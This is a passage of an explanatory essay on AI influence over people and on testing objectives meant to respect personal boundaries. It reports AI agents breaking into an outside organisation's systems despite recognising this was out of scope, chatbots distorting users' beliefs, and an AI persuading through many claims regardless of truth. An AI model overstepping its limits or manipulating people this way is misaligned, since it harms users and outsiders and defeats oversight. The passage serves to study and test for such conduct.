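The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that an AI had distorted someone's beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

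In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Training a model on those ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". If Steve asks for a message, reads it and sends it, he has accepted the AI's influence at every step. Only his later regret shows that something went wrong, and he may never return to the chatbot to express it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower limit.

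There are also reasons to be careful in the other direction. The study doesn't compare AI advice with advice from friends, who also encourage grudges and write one another's romantic messages. The classifier was within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so an error of one level can be quite large. The conversations that users rated became more troubling between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

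### Why a boundary test misses persuasion

The Claude study couldn't compare an AI's influence with a person's, but an experiment can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table compares the changes in their ratings with the changes after a neutral chat about something else.

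| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the topics. Hackenburg and colleagues then let most of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with the neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

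The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

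This influence doesn't count as infiltration, because it all arrives through the senses. Suppose a message raises the chance that Steve signs a contract from 20% to 60%. An observer who knows Steve's thoughts and has read the message will predict 60%. Learning that an AI wrote the message, or that the AI lied, would not improve the prediction, because those facts affect Steve only through the words he read. Infiltration is therefore 0 bits, and would be even if the message had raised the chance to 99%.

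Davidad's test, which allows only ordinary kinds of influence, might do slightly better if a designer decided that 300-word replies in under a second aren't part of ordinary conversation. The slowed-down AI in effect tested such a limit. But it was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, and it could have argued with millions of people at once. The limit would also delay useful messages, such as instructions for treating a burn.

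Another approach is to test the AI instead of Steve. A tester could tell the AI to sell Steve a contract in one conversation and to help him decide whether to sign it in another, then compare the facts it gives him. If it leaves out the cancellation fee only when it is selling, the omission serves the AI's goal rather than Steve's. The tester needs a standard for which facts Steve ought to hear, but doesn't need access to his thoughts.

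The experiments' findings are limited. Participants were paid volunteers who, in the opinion studies, talked with strangers for a median of 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. Someone who talks with an AI every day might be affected for longer, but this hasn't been tested.

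### A checklist for a proposed objective

In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into an outside organisation's computer systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope for their tasks. A system can know where a limit is and still cross it if respecting that limit isn't one of its goals.

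The tester has to put the system in situations where violating a person's boundary would help it finish its task. Asking it whether a plan would violate the boundary isn't enough. The tester also needs harmless cases, because an objective that forbids nearly everything will catch every violation. It helps to pair each violation with a harmless case that is as similar as possible.

| Should pass | Should fail | What the pair checks |
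|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removes Steve's tumour with his consent | The surgeon operates after Steve has changed his mind | Whether consent counts and can lapse |
| An electrician mends the thermostat, as Steve asked | The electrician also unplugs his heater | Whether permission covers only the task |
| Carol shouts to warn Steve about a car | Bob deafens him with an air horn | Whether the objective can tell hearing from injury |
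| Steve takes a pill that he has chosen | An AI puts the same pill in his food every day | Whether it notices interference that is completely predictable |
| An AI never touches Steve's brain | An AI alters one of his decisions in a thousand | Whether an average hides rare interference |
| An assistant waits for Carol to pass | The assistant freezes her to let Steve pass | Whether helping one person excuses a violation of another's boundary |

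The tester should then swap Steve's and Bob's names. If the objective treats everyone by the same rules, it should give the same answers. For a group-derived AI, the tester should also add to the group a thousand people who hate Steve, and check that the AI treats him no worse.

An objective that handles all these pairs correctly will still fail to prevent some harms. The designer should list these harms before the test, so that nobody mistakes a good result for protection against them.

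| Harm | Why the objective doesn't register it | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A box blocks the only hallway | Carol still controls her own movements | Rules for shared spaces |
| An AI closes the farms that it owns | It takes nothing that belongs to Steve | A guaranteed minimum of food |
| A chatbot talks Steve into a ruinous decision | Its words reach him through his senses | Limits on what an AI may try to persuade people to do |
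| An AI withholds a cure | Steve is no worse off than if the AI didn't exist | A duty to help, with a stated default |
| Bob has an AI torment minds that Steve would care about | Nothing reaches Steve | Protection for those minds, and a say for Steve over which goals about him the AI adopts |
| A language dies out because people prefer AI-made films | Everyone chose freely | Public support for the language |
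| An AI uses up the water that people will need in 2200 | Those people have no boundaries yet | A rule that protects whoever is alive then |

Even for violations that the objective registers, finding none means little unless the test includes many trials. Suppose a violation occurs in 0.076% of conversations, the rate at which the Claude study found severe potential to distort beliefs. HumanAgencyBench has 3,000 test messages. In that many conversations, a tester would expect to see about two violations and would have a 10% chance of seeing none.
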